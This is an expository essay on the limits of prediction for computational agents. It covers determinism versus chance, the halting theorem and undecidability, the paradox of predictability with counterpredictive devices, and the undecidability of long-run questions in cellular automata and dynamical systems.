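# What a Computational Agent Can Predict About the World It Inhabits and About Itself

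## How does an undetermined future differ from an unknowable one?

A computational agent takes in information, runs a program on it and acts on the result. A chess engine is one, and on some views of the mind, so is a person. An agent that tries to predict the world it belongs to can fail for several reasons, all of which people describe as "not knowing what will happen". The future may be open, meaning that the present does not determine it. It may already follow from the present, but with no way of working it out beforehand. Or the agent's forecast may change the outcome. Philosophers have argued about the open future since antiquity. The mathematics of what no method can work out dates from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing found limits to proof and to calculation. Forecasts that change the outcome became a separate topic in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly among British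 philosophers interested in free will.

A completely fixed future can be impossible to calculate, and an open future can have probabilities that are easy to compute. An open future is most easily confused with an incalculable one, because both leave the agent equally unable to tell what will happen.

### Determinism, chance and credence

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, call a universe deterministic when a law-like function takes its state U₀ at any chosen time to exactly one state Uₜ at any later time:

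$$U_t = f_L(U_0)$$

Without the word "law-like", every world would count as deterministic. Even for a world full of coin tosses, someone could write down the history afterwards as a list that pairs each moment with what happened then, and such a list is a function in the mathematical sense. Philosophers dispute what makes a function law-like, and Rummens and Cuypers leave the question open. A reasonable minimum is that the function also covers states the world might have been in but never was.

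The state must also be the complete state of the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a woman looks up, notices the blue light of Sirius and stays outdoors a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix this, because the light was still on its way from outside. Since that state left out the light, its failure to fix what she did is no evidence of indeterminism.

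Indeterminism is the absence of any such law-like function, so the complete state and the laws leave more than one future open. It can be rare. The same encyclopedia entry imagines a world where a particle appears from nothing once every thousand years in a region a thousand light-years in radius, and everything else is determined. Determinism is false in that world, though almost nobody would ever notice.

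Two kinds of probability go with this distinction. The French mathematician Laplace illustrates one of them in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) with three urns, one holding only black balls and the other two only white. Someone who doesn't know which is which should give probability 1/3 to drawing black from urn C. Someone who knows that urn A is white should give it 1/2, and someone who knows that A and B are both white should be certain that the ball will be black. Only the person's knowledge differs between these cases, since the contents of urn C stay the same. These probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The philosopher David Lewis calls credence "reasonable partial belief" in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*. Laplace thought all probability was of this kind, because he took every event to follow necessarily from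 earlier ones.

A chance, by contrast, comes from the laws of nature. If the laws give an atom a probability of one half of decaying within the hour, and nothing in the complete state of the world changes that probability, then the chance is one half whatever anybody believes. (Some philosophers also apply the word to deterministic worlds, for instance to the probabilities of statistical mechanics. In the narrower sense, every chance in a deterministic world is 0 or 1.) Lewis's Principal Principle links chance to credence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* states it, a person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that number as their credence. So a credence of one half may track a chance of one half, or it may only reflect ignorance of what an urn contains.

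### Algorithms and the halting theorem

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a clerk could follow without insight. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this definition exact by describing a machine that has a finite number of internal conditions and scans one square of a tape at a time. The current condition and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next, which can include printing or erasing a symbol, moving one square, and changing condition. An early example in the paper has four conditions and prints 010101… forever. Turing called machines that are fully determined in this way "automatic". He set aside "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator makes an arbitrary choice, so the paper contains small models of both a deterministic and an indeterministic world. He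 also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other automatic machine once that machine's description is on its tape.

Something is computable if a program exists that always finishes with the right answer. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers every question in the class correctly.

The standard example of an undecidable problem is whether a given program ever halts on a given input. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) sketches the proof, which starts by assuming that some program D always outputs the correct answer. We can then use D to build a second program, H. Given the code of any program p, H runs D to determine whether p halts when it receives its own code as input. If D outputs yes, H loops forever; if D outputs no, H halts. So when H receives its own code, it halts exactly when D outputs that it does not. D is therefore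 wrong about this case, and no such D exists.

This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal predictor predicts. The name comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's code. H reverses every entry on the diagonal, so it cannot match any row.

### One question and a whole class of questions

The theorem is about an infinite class of questions, so it doesn't imply that any single question in the class is undecidable. Whether a particular program halts is decidable, because either a program that prints YES or one that prints NO answers the question correctly, even if, as Poonen remarks, nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum many-body physics, extends the point to any finite class. For ν questions there are 2^ν possible answer sheets, one of which is correct,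 and a program can print it.

The theorem does not apply to single future events. Whether a certain person will press a certain button at noon, for example, cannot be undecidable in this sense.

People have sometimes worked out which machines in a finite set halt. There are finitely many Turing machines with five states. Scientific American's *Mathematicians Have Finally Found the Fifth ‘Busiest Beaver’* reports that an international collaboration has proved that any of them still running 47,176,870 steps after starting on a blank tape will run forever. Anyone can now settle whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps.

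Logicians also call a sentence undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, though "unprovable in that theory" is a safer phrase. For example, a machine could search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halt if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. It had 7,910 states, and according to the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* it relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. By 21 October 2026 the wiki listed a machine with 215 states, along with a computer-checkable proof. That machine still either halts or doesn't. ZFC is too weak to prove which,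 but a stronger theory that assumes ZFC is consistent can.

The two notions connect in one direction. Suppose a program can list a theory's axioms, and the theory proves no false answers about some class of questions. If the theory settled every question in the class, a program could decide the class by generating the theory's proofs one after another until it found each answer. So if the class is undecidable, it contains questions the theory cannot settle. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many of these, because a program could store the answers to a finite number of exceptions.

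The converse fails, because an answer can be determined and still be unprovable. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studies quantum systems on square grids. A system passes on a grid if a single state minimises every local interaction energy at once, and the question is whether it passes on grids of every size. For each number d of basic states available at a site, there is a cutoff size such that any system that passes on a grid of that size passes on all grids. The question is therefore decidable for each d. Yet there is a system that passes on every grid although ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that it does. ZFC proves that a cutoff exists for that system's value of d, but it cannot prove that any specific number is large enough.

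### Four ways of not knowing

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) lists many sources of uncertainty about a physical system. Four of the most important differ in what would remove them.

An agent may be unable to predict even a determined future because it lacks precise enough measurements. In a chaotic system, small errors grow fast. If an error doubles every day, a measurement good to one part in a million is useless for prediction after about twenty days, and an instrument a thousand times better adds only ten more. Better instruments may not always be possible, even in principle. Fankhauser and colleagues construct a deterministic theory in which an agent made of the same stuff as the things it measures can never learn both the position and the momentum of an object.

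A predictor may lack the computing power to work out a determined future in time, and a faster calculator would be enough to remove this kind of ignorance. Laplace says that Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would perturb it and, "after immense calculations", put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. If the arithmetic had taken him a few years longer, the comet would have returned before he finished the forecast.

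There may be no algorithm that answers every question of the relevant kind, even if the agent has perfect data and as much time and memory as it likes. Svozil's *Indeterminism and Randomness Through Physics* (2018) warns against overstating this result, because the system still evolves deterministically step by step and nothing rules out successful predictions in particular cases. The five-state machines, for example, were solved with ingenuity.

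Finally, there may be no settled fact yet. The complete state and the laws entail neither answer, so nothing in the present, however well measured and however cleverly analysed, will give it away. The most an agent can get in advance is the correct chance, if the laws supply one. ("Settled" here means entailed by the present state and the laws. A philosopher who holds that statements about tomorrow are already true today can accept all of this.)

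### Four small worlds

Determinism and decidability vary independently, and four toy worlds fill all the combinations.

| | One program answers every long-run question of the kind asked | No program answers them all |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | A twelve-hour clock | A universal machine |
| **Indeterministic** | A random walk on five cells (the questions are about chances) | A universal machine beside a coin it never reads |

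The clock's hand moves one hour per tick, so if it starts at s, after t ticks it points to s + t, minus as many twelves as necessary. Watching it for twelve ticks is enough to find out whether it will ever point to 7. The same method works for any deterministic world with n possible states, however complicated its laws, because the world must return to an earlier state by the nth tick, and from then on it repeats the same cycle.

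This argument does not apply to a universal machine, because its tape has no end and so it need never repeat itself. With a fixed length of tape, it would eventually halt or repeat. Its next move can be found by looking up one line in a table, and its state after a million moves can be found by running it for at most a million moves. But deciding whether it will ever halt, for every possible starting tape, is the halting problem again. An observer who waits long enough will see the machine halt if it ever does, but no amount of waiting can show that it never will. Even so, each starting tape determines from the outset whether the machine will halt.

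For the random walk, number the cells 1 to 5 and put a walker on cell 3. At each tick the walker moves left or right, with chance one half each way, and stops on reaching either end. Nothing in the world's state determines which end that will be. The chances, though, are easy. Write h(i) for the chance of finishing at cell 5 from cell i. Then h(1) = 0, h(5) = 1, and in between each value is the average of its two neighbours:

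$$h(i) = \tfrac{1}{2}h(i-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(i+1), \quad\text{so}\quad h(i) = \frac{i-1}{4}$$

A walker that starts in the middle cell has a 1/2 chance of stopping at each end. Whenever it is in the middle cell, it has a 1/2 chance of stopping within the next two ticks, so the chance that it is still walking after 2k ticks is (1/2)^k, which soon becomes negligible. An agent can know all these probabilities exactly and still guess the wrong end half the time.

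In the last world, a universal machine runs while someone tosses a fair coin next to it, and the coin never affects the tape. The coin makes the world indeterministic, and the machine makes questions about the world's long-run behavior undecidable. Removing the coin would leave the halting problem as hard as before, and replacing the machine with a clock would still leave the next toss undetermined. Both limits can also apply to a single question. The chance that the first toss lands heads and the machine eventually halts is 1/2 if the machine halts and 0 if it does not. A program that computed this chance for every starting tape would solve the halting problem, so the laws and the state fix a chance that no general method can find.

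### Predictors outside the world and inside it

Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse the data. For this intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon, and it is the model for what Rummens and Cuypers call an external predictor, which stands outside the universe, knows U₀ and f_L, and affects nothing by its predictions. They assume that determinism makes the future predictable to such a being, but stay neutral about what sort of being it is.

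This leaves open how the intellect works. If it runs a program, it can compute the state of the universal-machine world at any given date, but it cannot answer every question about whether something will ever happen. If it can somehow survey the whole infinite history at once, the halting theorem does not apply to it, because it is not computing. In either case, if it knows only the present state and the laws, the best prediction it can make about the walker on cell 3 is a probability of one half.

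An embedded predictor, including its instruments and memory, is a physical part of the world it predicts, and it has to finish its calculation before the event. Laplace said the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the all-predicting intellect he imagined. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on determinism goes further and concludes that, for finite agents in the world, predictability and determinism have no logical connection. This seems right as a claim about entailment, since a deterministic world can be too chaotic for its inhabitants to forecast and an indeterministic one can contain very reliable clocks. An embedded predictor also faces a problem that more data and faster arithmetic would not obviously solve. Its forecast is an event in the world, so a counterpredictive device can learn the forecast of its own behaviour and make that forecast false by doing the opposite.

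## Can part of a deterministic world predict the rest of it?

A counterpredictive device needs little more than a sensor and a switch. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a predictor faces a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 the predictor must press a red or a blue button to record its forecast. It knows every law of nature, has all the computing power it needs and understands how the box works. But a small circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb. The predictor should be able to get the colour right because the world is deterministic, but the circuit makes every forecast it records wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

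### Popper and MacKay

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in a world of classical physics, a machine could not predict everything about its own future. One of his arguments used Gödel's work on incompleteness. Two others concern a separate problem, whether a machine can describe itself completely. In Rummens and Cuypers's reconstruction of the Gödel argument, someone asks a computer to predict whether, at some later time, it will be able to determine if the information it then holds is consistent. The consistency question is undecidable for the machine, so Popper inferred that the machine cannot predict whether it will answer it. According to Takács, Popper took such limits to show that the universe as a whole is indeterministic.

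Rummens and Cuypers reply that the machine need not attempt the question. A better predictor would print an error message when given a purely mathematical problem, and it could predict that message in advance like any other physical event. Their objection can be extended to a machine that does attempt the problem. By any given date, it would either have printed an answer or not, and an observer could find out which by running a faster copy. Gödel's theorem limits what the machine can prove, but that limit does not by itself establish the unpredictable event Popper needs.

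From 1960 onwards, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay examined what happens when a person learns a prediction of their own choice. Suppose the brain is deterministic, and a computer reads a person's brain state without disturbing it and calculates what they will choose. If the person then learns the result, their brain changes. Takács sets this out as two inferences. The laws L and the brain state S yield a prediction P. Once the person knows P, the state is S with P added, and the laws may then yield a different prediction, P′. MacKay concluded that a free choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it, even if the brain is a machine.

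Learning a forecast of their own decision changes a person's brain, but the person can still make the same choice. A man who hears that he will take an umbrella out into the rain will probably take it. Takács infers from the change in the brain that people can never predict their own decisions with certainty, but she shows only that learning a forecast can make the forecast wrong.

MacKay had a stronger premise. Rummens and Cuypers report that he counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard or believed it. On this definition, statements about future human choices have no truth value. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans objected that the definition begs the question, and they seem right. If I open a sealed forecast of my vote after the election and it names the candidate I chose, the forecast was true in any ordinary sense, even though reading it earlier might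 have changed my vote. Landsberg and Evans also noted, as did the statistician I. J. Good, that a programmer can easily make a computer falsify any prediction it receives, by having it output 1 on receiving 0 and 0 on receiving 1. The paradox can therefore arise without consciousness or free will.

### Working out a secret forecast

A predictor could keep the chooser from defying a prediction by keeping it secret. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that secrecy isn't enough. In his central case, nobody tells the chooser the prediction, but the chooser knows what data the predictor has, repeats the predictor's calculation and then does something else.

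He calls a chooser contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more to the chooser than the difference in value between the best and worst options. Suppose there are two options, worth 10 and 6, and surprise is worth 5. If the predictor expects the better option, the worse one is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the chooser takes it. If surprise were worth only 3, the chooser would take the better option and the predictor would be right.

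Suppose the predictor's data correctly imply that the chooser will pick option *a*. The chooser has the same data and enough computing power to draw the same conclusion, so he knows that the predictor expects *a*. He therefore picks something else, which contradicts the assumption. So the data imply either a false prediction or none. If the chooser instead tossed a coin to decide between two options, the predictor would still be right half the time.

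The predictor can still succeed by using data the chooser doesn't have. But Scriven points out that the limit returns once the chooser gets that data too. He compares this to Gödel's theorem, where every strengthening of the axioms leaves some new sentence unprovable.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor can do all the calculation its task requires, and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, must also have time to duplicate that calculation. But the amount of work each has to do depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the "Compatibility Premise" that some pair of amounts lets both finish.

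A toy case shows how the premise can fail. Suppose the predictor works by reproducing every step of the avoider's calculation and then adding at least one step of its own, and the avoider treats the predictor's calculation in the same way. If the predictor needs p steps and the avoider q, then

$$p \ge q + 1 \quad\text{and}\quad q \ge p + 1$$

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so the predictor and the avoider can't both finish. If the predictor finishes, the avoider hasn't found out the forecast and can't deliberately defy it. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

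Lewis and Richardson grant that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict. They deny the stronger conclusion Scriven wanted, that there is one avoider no predictor can predict. Scriven could try to reach that conclusion by giving the avoider unlimited time to calculate. But the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then, unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all, both would calculate forever and the avoider would never choose.

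This is a good objection to the secret version. It has no force against Holton's box, which only has to sense a button.

### From P = A to P = not-P

Rummens and Cuypers make the announcement part of the set-up, and they let the predictor measure and calculate as well as it likes. The world is in state U₀ at time t₀. At t₁ a predictor inside the world prints a digit P, either 0 or 1. At a later time t₂ another system performs an action A, also 0 or 1. In Holton's box we can let 0 stand for red and 1 for blue. Because the world is deterministic, there are law-like functions g and h such that

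$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

These two equations already fix the printed digit and the action. An external predictor makes a separate forecast, P\*, and succeeds if

$$P^* = A$$

Nothing in the first two equations restricts P\*, so it can take whatever value A has. There are three equations and three unknowns. For the embedded predictor, success means

$$P = A$$

This is also a third equation, but it adds no new unknown. The initial state has already fixed P and A, which may or may not be equal.

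Now suppose that the second system receives the forecast and responds to it. Its action then depends on P by some rule f, so A = f(P), and a successful forecast has to satisfy

$$P = f(P)$$

With yes-or-no forecasts there are only four possible rules.

| How the system responds | A = f(P) | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| Does 0 whatever it hears | 0 | 0 |
| Does 1 whatever it hears | 1 | 1 |
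| Does what the forecast says | P | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | not-P | None |

The last row is the counterpredictive device. It turns the requirement for success into P = not-P, which neither digit satisfies. (A forecast stated as a probability has more values to choose from, and that changes the problem.)

Rummens and Cuypers say that equations of the form P = f(P) will generally have no solution, which seems too strong. Three of the four rules above have one. With n options there are nⁿ possible rules, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no solution, so that any announced forecast fails. That is a quarter of the rules for two options, about 35 percent for ten, and never more than about 37 percent. These counts don't measure how common each rule is in nature, but they give no reason to expect that most announced forecasts must fail.

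Their argument is stronger for the philosopher Alvin Goldman's "book of life", a complete and correct biography that its subject reads without making it false. They accept that such a book could exist in some deterministic world, but call it a quirky exception, because every passage that the reader might react to would need a solution. Suppose there are a hundred such passages, each a yes-or-no forecast with a response rule drawn at random from the four. The chance that they all have solutions is (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion.

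Everything is still determined even though no forecast satisfies P = not-P. Suppose the predictor's program prints 0 if it finds no forecast that would still be correct after being announced. The initial state then fixes P = 0, the device outputs A = 1, and an external predictor correctly forecasts P\* = 1. The embedded predictor can also work out that it will print 0 and that the device will output 1. But it can't print 1 as a correct forecast, because the device would then output 0.

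Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the correct answer, A = 1, can be physically stored in the predictor's memory. So a prediction can be physical and still be correct. The problem arises when the device receives the prediction. The predictor could also refuse to answer or choose at random. Either would count as a failure, although someone who knew the full state of a deterministic world could foresee that failure too.

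Rummens and Cuypers use this case to identify a mistake in Scriven's argument. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must imply a false prediction or none at all. But the initial state and the laws imply a true prediction, A = 1, which the predictor fails to announce. A fact can follow from some information even if no one who has that information can both derive the fact and act on it in the required way.

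A quiet onlooker inside the world could also predict the bulb by watching which button the predictor presses. Scriven answers that a chooser might want to defy the onlooker as well, but he concedes that someone with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. With two bulbs, if one predictor names red and another names blue, one of them will be right.

Most forecasts avoid the problem because they barely affect what they predict. Calculating Jupiter's orbit exerts a minute gravitational pull on Jupiter, as Rummens and Cuypers note, but astronomers can ignore it. Popper imagined a "one-way membrane" that would let information reach the predictor while letting no influence out. No physical predictor has one, but an astronomer predicting a planet's orbit comes close enough. Pollsters have more difficulty because published polls affect who turns out to vote.

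### Why faster calculation does not help

The predictor cannot make its forecast correct by allowing for the device's reversal. If it plans to say 0, it can foresee that the device will do 1 and say 1 instead, but then the device will do 0. Lewis and Richardson point out that it makes no difference how many times the predictor changes its forecast, because the device acts on the last one. Several writers, including Good, nevertheless treated the paradox as a race that the faster calculator would win.

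Rummens and Cuypers consider how such a race could go. If both sides calculate at finite speeds and keep responding to each other until the moment of action, the faster one may win. But an engineer can defeat any predictor by building a faster device. If both calculate infinitely fast, the forecast flips between 0 and 1 without settling.

An infinitely fast predictor can beat a device of finite speed, but only by waiting until the device has no time to respond. Suppose the circuit in Holton's box needs a millisecond to switch bulbs. A predictor that presses its button half a millisecond before noon can be right, though a prediction made that late is hardly a forecast. If the predictor must press the button at 11:59, the circuit has a full minute to respond. However much the predictor calculates before then, the device still acts after it.

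### Is the paradox a halting problem?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Turing's halting theorem. According to Takács, who sides with him, Gijsbers argues that an external predictor reasoning from the initial state and the laws must follow some algorithm. If the world can run the same algorithm, a device inside the world can use it to calculate the prediction about its own behaviour and do the opposite, as in the proof of the halting theorem. The predictor's algorithm will then fail for that device, even though the predictor is outside the universe and never revealed its prediction.

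Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct, but denies that undecidability explains every case of the paradox. The case with the default prediction P = 0 supports him, because everything in it is decidable.

The deadline probably explains the difference. Suppose a deterministic world moves in discrete steps, and an external predictor simulates it one step at a time up to noon. The simulation always finishes and gives the right colour. A device inside the world that tried to run the same simulation would have to simulate itself running it, and would still be busy at noon. The external simulation will show whatever the device's wiring makes it do at that point. Now remove the deadline, and let the device light a bulb only when its simulation finishes. The simulation can't finish until the simulated device lights a bulb, and the simulated device is waiting for a simulation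 of its own. Neither ever finishes, and a simulator outside the world that runs until a bulb lights will never finish either. So undecidability arises when the question is what the device will *eventually* do, and Rummens and Cuypers asked only about a fixed time.

Rummens also notes that the device can only target a particular algorithm. If the external predictor switches to another one, the device can't adjust, because it receives no information from outside the universe. He has since questioned the idea of an external predictor, because nobody has said clearly what powers it has, and he suggests that philosophers should probably drop it. Doing so would barely weaken his earlier argument, because the equations P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) already fix what happens, whether or not anyone outside the universe works it out.

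Takács goes further than Gijsbers and concludes that no deterministic system can be predicted, even by an omniscient predictor. The halting theorem doesn't support this, since many deterministic systems, such as clocks, are easy to predict. She also says that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism", by which she means the doctrine that a predictor could in principle calculate every event in advance. Even if that doctrine is false, the complete state of the world and the laws could still fix the future.

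### Oracles and lucky guesses

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks why determinism doesn't lead to a contradiction. She defines a natural oracle as a part of the universe that can predict all future events from its knowledge of the past. Determinism seems to allow such oracles. It also clearly allows a tabletop machine that is told which of its two lights, red or green, will turn on, and then turns on the other. If an oracle announced its forecast to this machine, either the forecast would be false or the machine would fail to falsify it.

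Ismael compares this to stories about time travel. In one, from the philosopher of physics John Earman, a rocket can fire a probe into the past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if a sensor detects the probe's return. So the rocket fires the probe if and only if it doesn't. To keep such stories consistent, writers have to add accidents, such as a jammed gun or a banana peel in the time traveller's path. Ismael finds it hard to believe that ordinary deterministic physics, without time travel, would need such accidents. She concludes that determinism never implied that oracles were possible.

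Ismael's argument is clearest in special relativity, where no influence travels faster than light. If a flash of light leaves a point half a light-minute from Holton's box at 11:59, it arrives at 11:59:30, in time to affect what the box does at noon. But no signal from the flash could have reached the predictor by the time it pressed the button. So the events that together determine the outcome never all lie in the predictor's past. Newtonian physics has no such speed limit, but Ismael argues that however many facts a predictor collects, they don't entail that there are no others, and one more body somewhere could exert a force that changes the result.

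In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to *know* that its information is complete. In a Newtonian world, it could collect all the facts about some past moment and correctly guess that it had them all. Dorst also imagines a world like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose next states depend on their neighbours, but with clearly marked edges, so that an inhabitant could apparently survey all of it. The paradox returns if either predictor correctly calculates what the device will do and announces the answer.

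Dorst prefers an answer that Ismael gave in her 2016 book, *How Physics Makes Us Free*. It relies on the Humean view that laws summarise everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. On this view, the laws depend partly on future events, as a melody depends on notes that the pianist has not yet played. If a predictor bases a forecast on its guess about the laws, and the device falsifies the forecast, that event becomes part of what the laws summarise, and the guess was wrong. Dorst admits that this works only if facts about the future do not exist yet, a view that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

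That is a large concession, and it may not be necessary. In a deterministic world, the past state that the predictor tries to guess fixes what the predictor will guess and announce. If this state leads to an honest announcement and a working device, the device will light the bulb that the predictor did not announce, so the predictor must have made a mistake about the state, the laws or the arithmetic. No possible state leads to a correct guess, a correct calculation, an honest announcement and a working device all together, so the later event did not cause the mistake. If the predictor is allowed to announce something other than what it worked out, as in the default case, its guess can be correct.

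Dorst would probably reply that this only restates the impossibility, and that we should prefer an explanation if we can find one, as mathematicians prefer proofs that show why a theorem is true. But Dorst also observes that nobody demanded a further explanation of why a halting-tester can't exist, although that proof has the same structure.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that resolving the paradox does not require denying that oracles are possible. They compare the paradox to someone who says that he correctly predicts you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that because you have heard this, you will choose not to have them. This is incoherent, and we can see that without a theory of light cones or laws. On their view, an oracle could exist as long as it never announced its forecast to a working counterpredictive device.

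Garrett and Joaquin also state the paradox without assuming determinism. They imagine an omniscient being that receives information from the future instead of calculating, and tells the device how it will act. The device then does the opposite, which produces the same contradiction. Holton's box doesn't need determinism either. Suppose the decay of an atom decides which button the predictor presses, so that nothing in the past settles the forecast. The circuit still lights the other bulb, so the forecast is still wrong. The equation P = not-P has no solution however P comes about, so an inhabitant who saw the box make a thousand forecasts fail could not tell from this whether the world was deterministic.

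## What does undecidability put out of reach when the laws are known?

Holton's box defeats a predictor by sensing its forecast. But even when nothing reacts to the forecast, some predictions may be out of reach. An agent that knows the deterministic laws and the exact state of a system can work out any later state one step at a time, but it may still have no general way to find out whether something will *ever* happen.

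### Computers made of cells, and of one moving particle

The Game of Life is an endless grid of square cells, each on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off or stays off. Some small groups of cells travel across the grid. Streams of these groups can serve as signals, and their collisions as logic gates. Enough gates can form a universal computer, so a starting pattern can encode any program.

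We can arrange the pattern so that a certain signal appears if and only if the encoded program halts. If some method could tell, for every starting pattern, whether a given arrangement of cells will ever appear, we could solve the halting problem by translating the program into a pattern and checking whether the signal will appear. So no such method exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, give another version of the question, whether a starting pattern will ever die down.

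The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together by one local rule. Even a single row of cells can be enough to carry out any computation. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* for Rule 110, in which a cell is on at the next tick if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on.

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, argued that a single particle bouncing between mirrors can simulate a Turing machine. Moore represents the machine's tape of 0s and 1s as a point in a square. The digits to the right of the position being scanned give one coordinate, and the digits to the left give the other. Each move of the machine changes a few digits near that position and shifts the rest by one place, which rearranges blocks of the square while stretching them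 in one direction and squeezing them in the other. A finite set of flat and parabolic mirrors can do this to a particle that keeps passing through the square. The digits also encode the machine's internal state, so halting corresponds to the particle landing in a particular block. Whether it will ever land there is undecidable, even for an agent that knows the starting point exactly.

Undecidability differs from chaos. In the chaotic system that Moore uses for comparison, each step only shifts the digits of the starting point, so an agent that knows about t of those digits can look up the answer for t steps ahead. Better instruments would therefore help with the chaotic system but not with Moore's particle, even though the particle's neighbouring paths typically separate more slowly than in chaos.

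*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes Moore's step from mirrors to a smooth force field as a not very precise outline. *On the universality of potential well dynamics* (2017) gives a rigorous version, which may need more than three spatial dimensions. But its result concerns one explicit path, and any single yes-or-no question is decidable, because either a program that always prints YES or one that always prints NO answers it correctly.

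### Waiting for an answer

As with the universal machine, the agent can confirm by waiting that the event happens, but if it never happens, the agent may only ever learn that it hasn't happened yet.

The agent can sometimes prove that something will never happen. For example, it can prove that a two-by-two block of live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes. But whether something will ever happen is undecidable in general, so no reliable theory whose axioms a program can list proves every true statement of this kind.

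The agent can't set a safe time limit either. Only finitely many patterns fit in a square of n by n cells, so there is some tick by which every signal that will ever appear has appeared. But no program can compute that tick, or any larger number, for every n, because simulating each pattern up to that point would settle whether a signal ever appears. The necessary wait therefore grows faster than any computable function of n. The Busy Beaver function also grows this way, and the step limit for five-state Turing machines is one of its early values. Svozil suggests the function as a measure of how much a deterministic system can grow before it halts.

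Waiting can't settle some questions, whichever answer is true. For example, no finite stretch of history is enough for the agent to tell whether a cell will turn on infinitely often.

A deadline makes all these questions decidable, because the agent can simulate the world up to that tick, t, and check the answer. Moore and Nordahl, in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, put the number of steps on one processor at about t^(d+1) for a d-dimensional grid, because the simulation only needs to include cells close enough to influence the answer. For a million ticks of the Game of Life, this is about 10¹⁸ updates. With a processor for every cell, it takes about a million rounds, but the predictor is then as large as the region it predicts.

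### Can a predictor outrun the world?

A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event, so the agent needs a shortcut. A time-limited version of the halting proof shows that no shortcut works for every program.

Suppose a program D takes any program, its input and a deadline t, and always determines correctly, in at most t/10 steps, whether that program will output 1 by step t. We can then build a second program, H, which takes the code of a program p and sets a generous deadline, such as t = 2ⁿ for a code of n symbols. H uses D to check whether p will output 1 by step t when given its own code. It then outputs 0 if D answers yes and 1 if D answers no. Running D takes at most a tenth of the time, so H finishes before the deadline. When H is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong.

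Lewis and Richardson objected to Scriven that the chooser might not have time to repeat the predictor's calculation. This proof avoids the objection because D is fast enough for H to repeat D's calculation in time. If D needed more than t steps, H would miss its deadline and D could be right.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) uses a general result, the time hierarchy theorem, to show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than roughly the square of a logarithm. An engineer can always gain a constant factor by redesigning the machine, and can sometimes gain more by adding hardware. For example, checking whether a word of length n is a palindrome takes about n² steps on a machine with one tape, but about n on a machine with two. The theorem only rules out a fast method that works for all programs, since a program can simply print any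 single answer.

Undecidability also leaves open whether many processors working in parallel could predict much faster than one. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but half a million processors adding in pairs need only twenty rounds. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in time bounded by a power of the input's length. NC is the class that a reasonable number of processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the *logarithm* of that length. A problem in P is P-complete if every problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If any P-complete problem were in NC, everything in P would be too.

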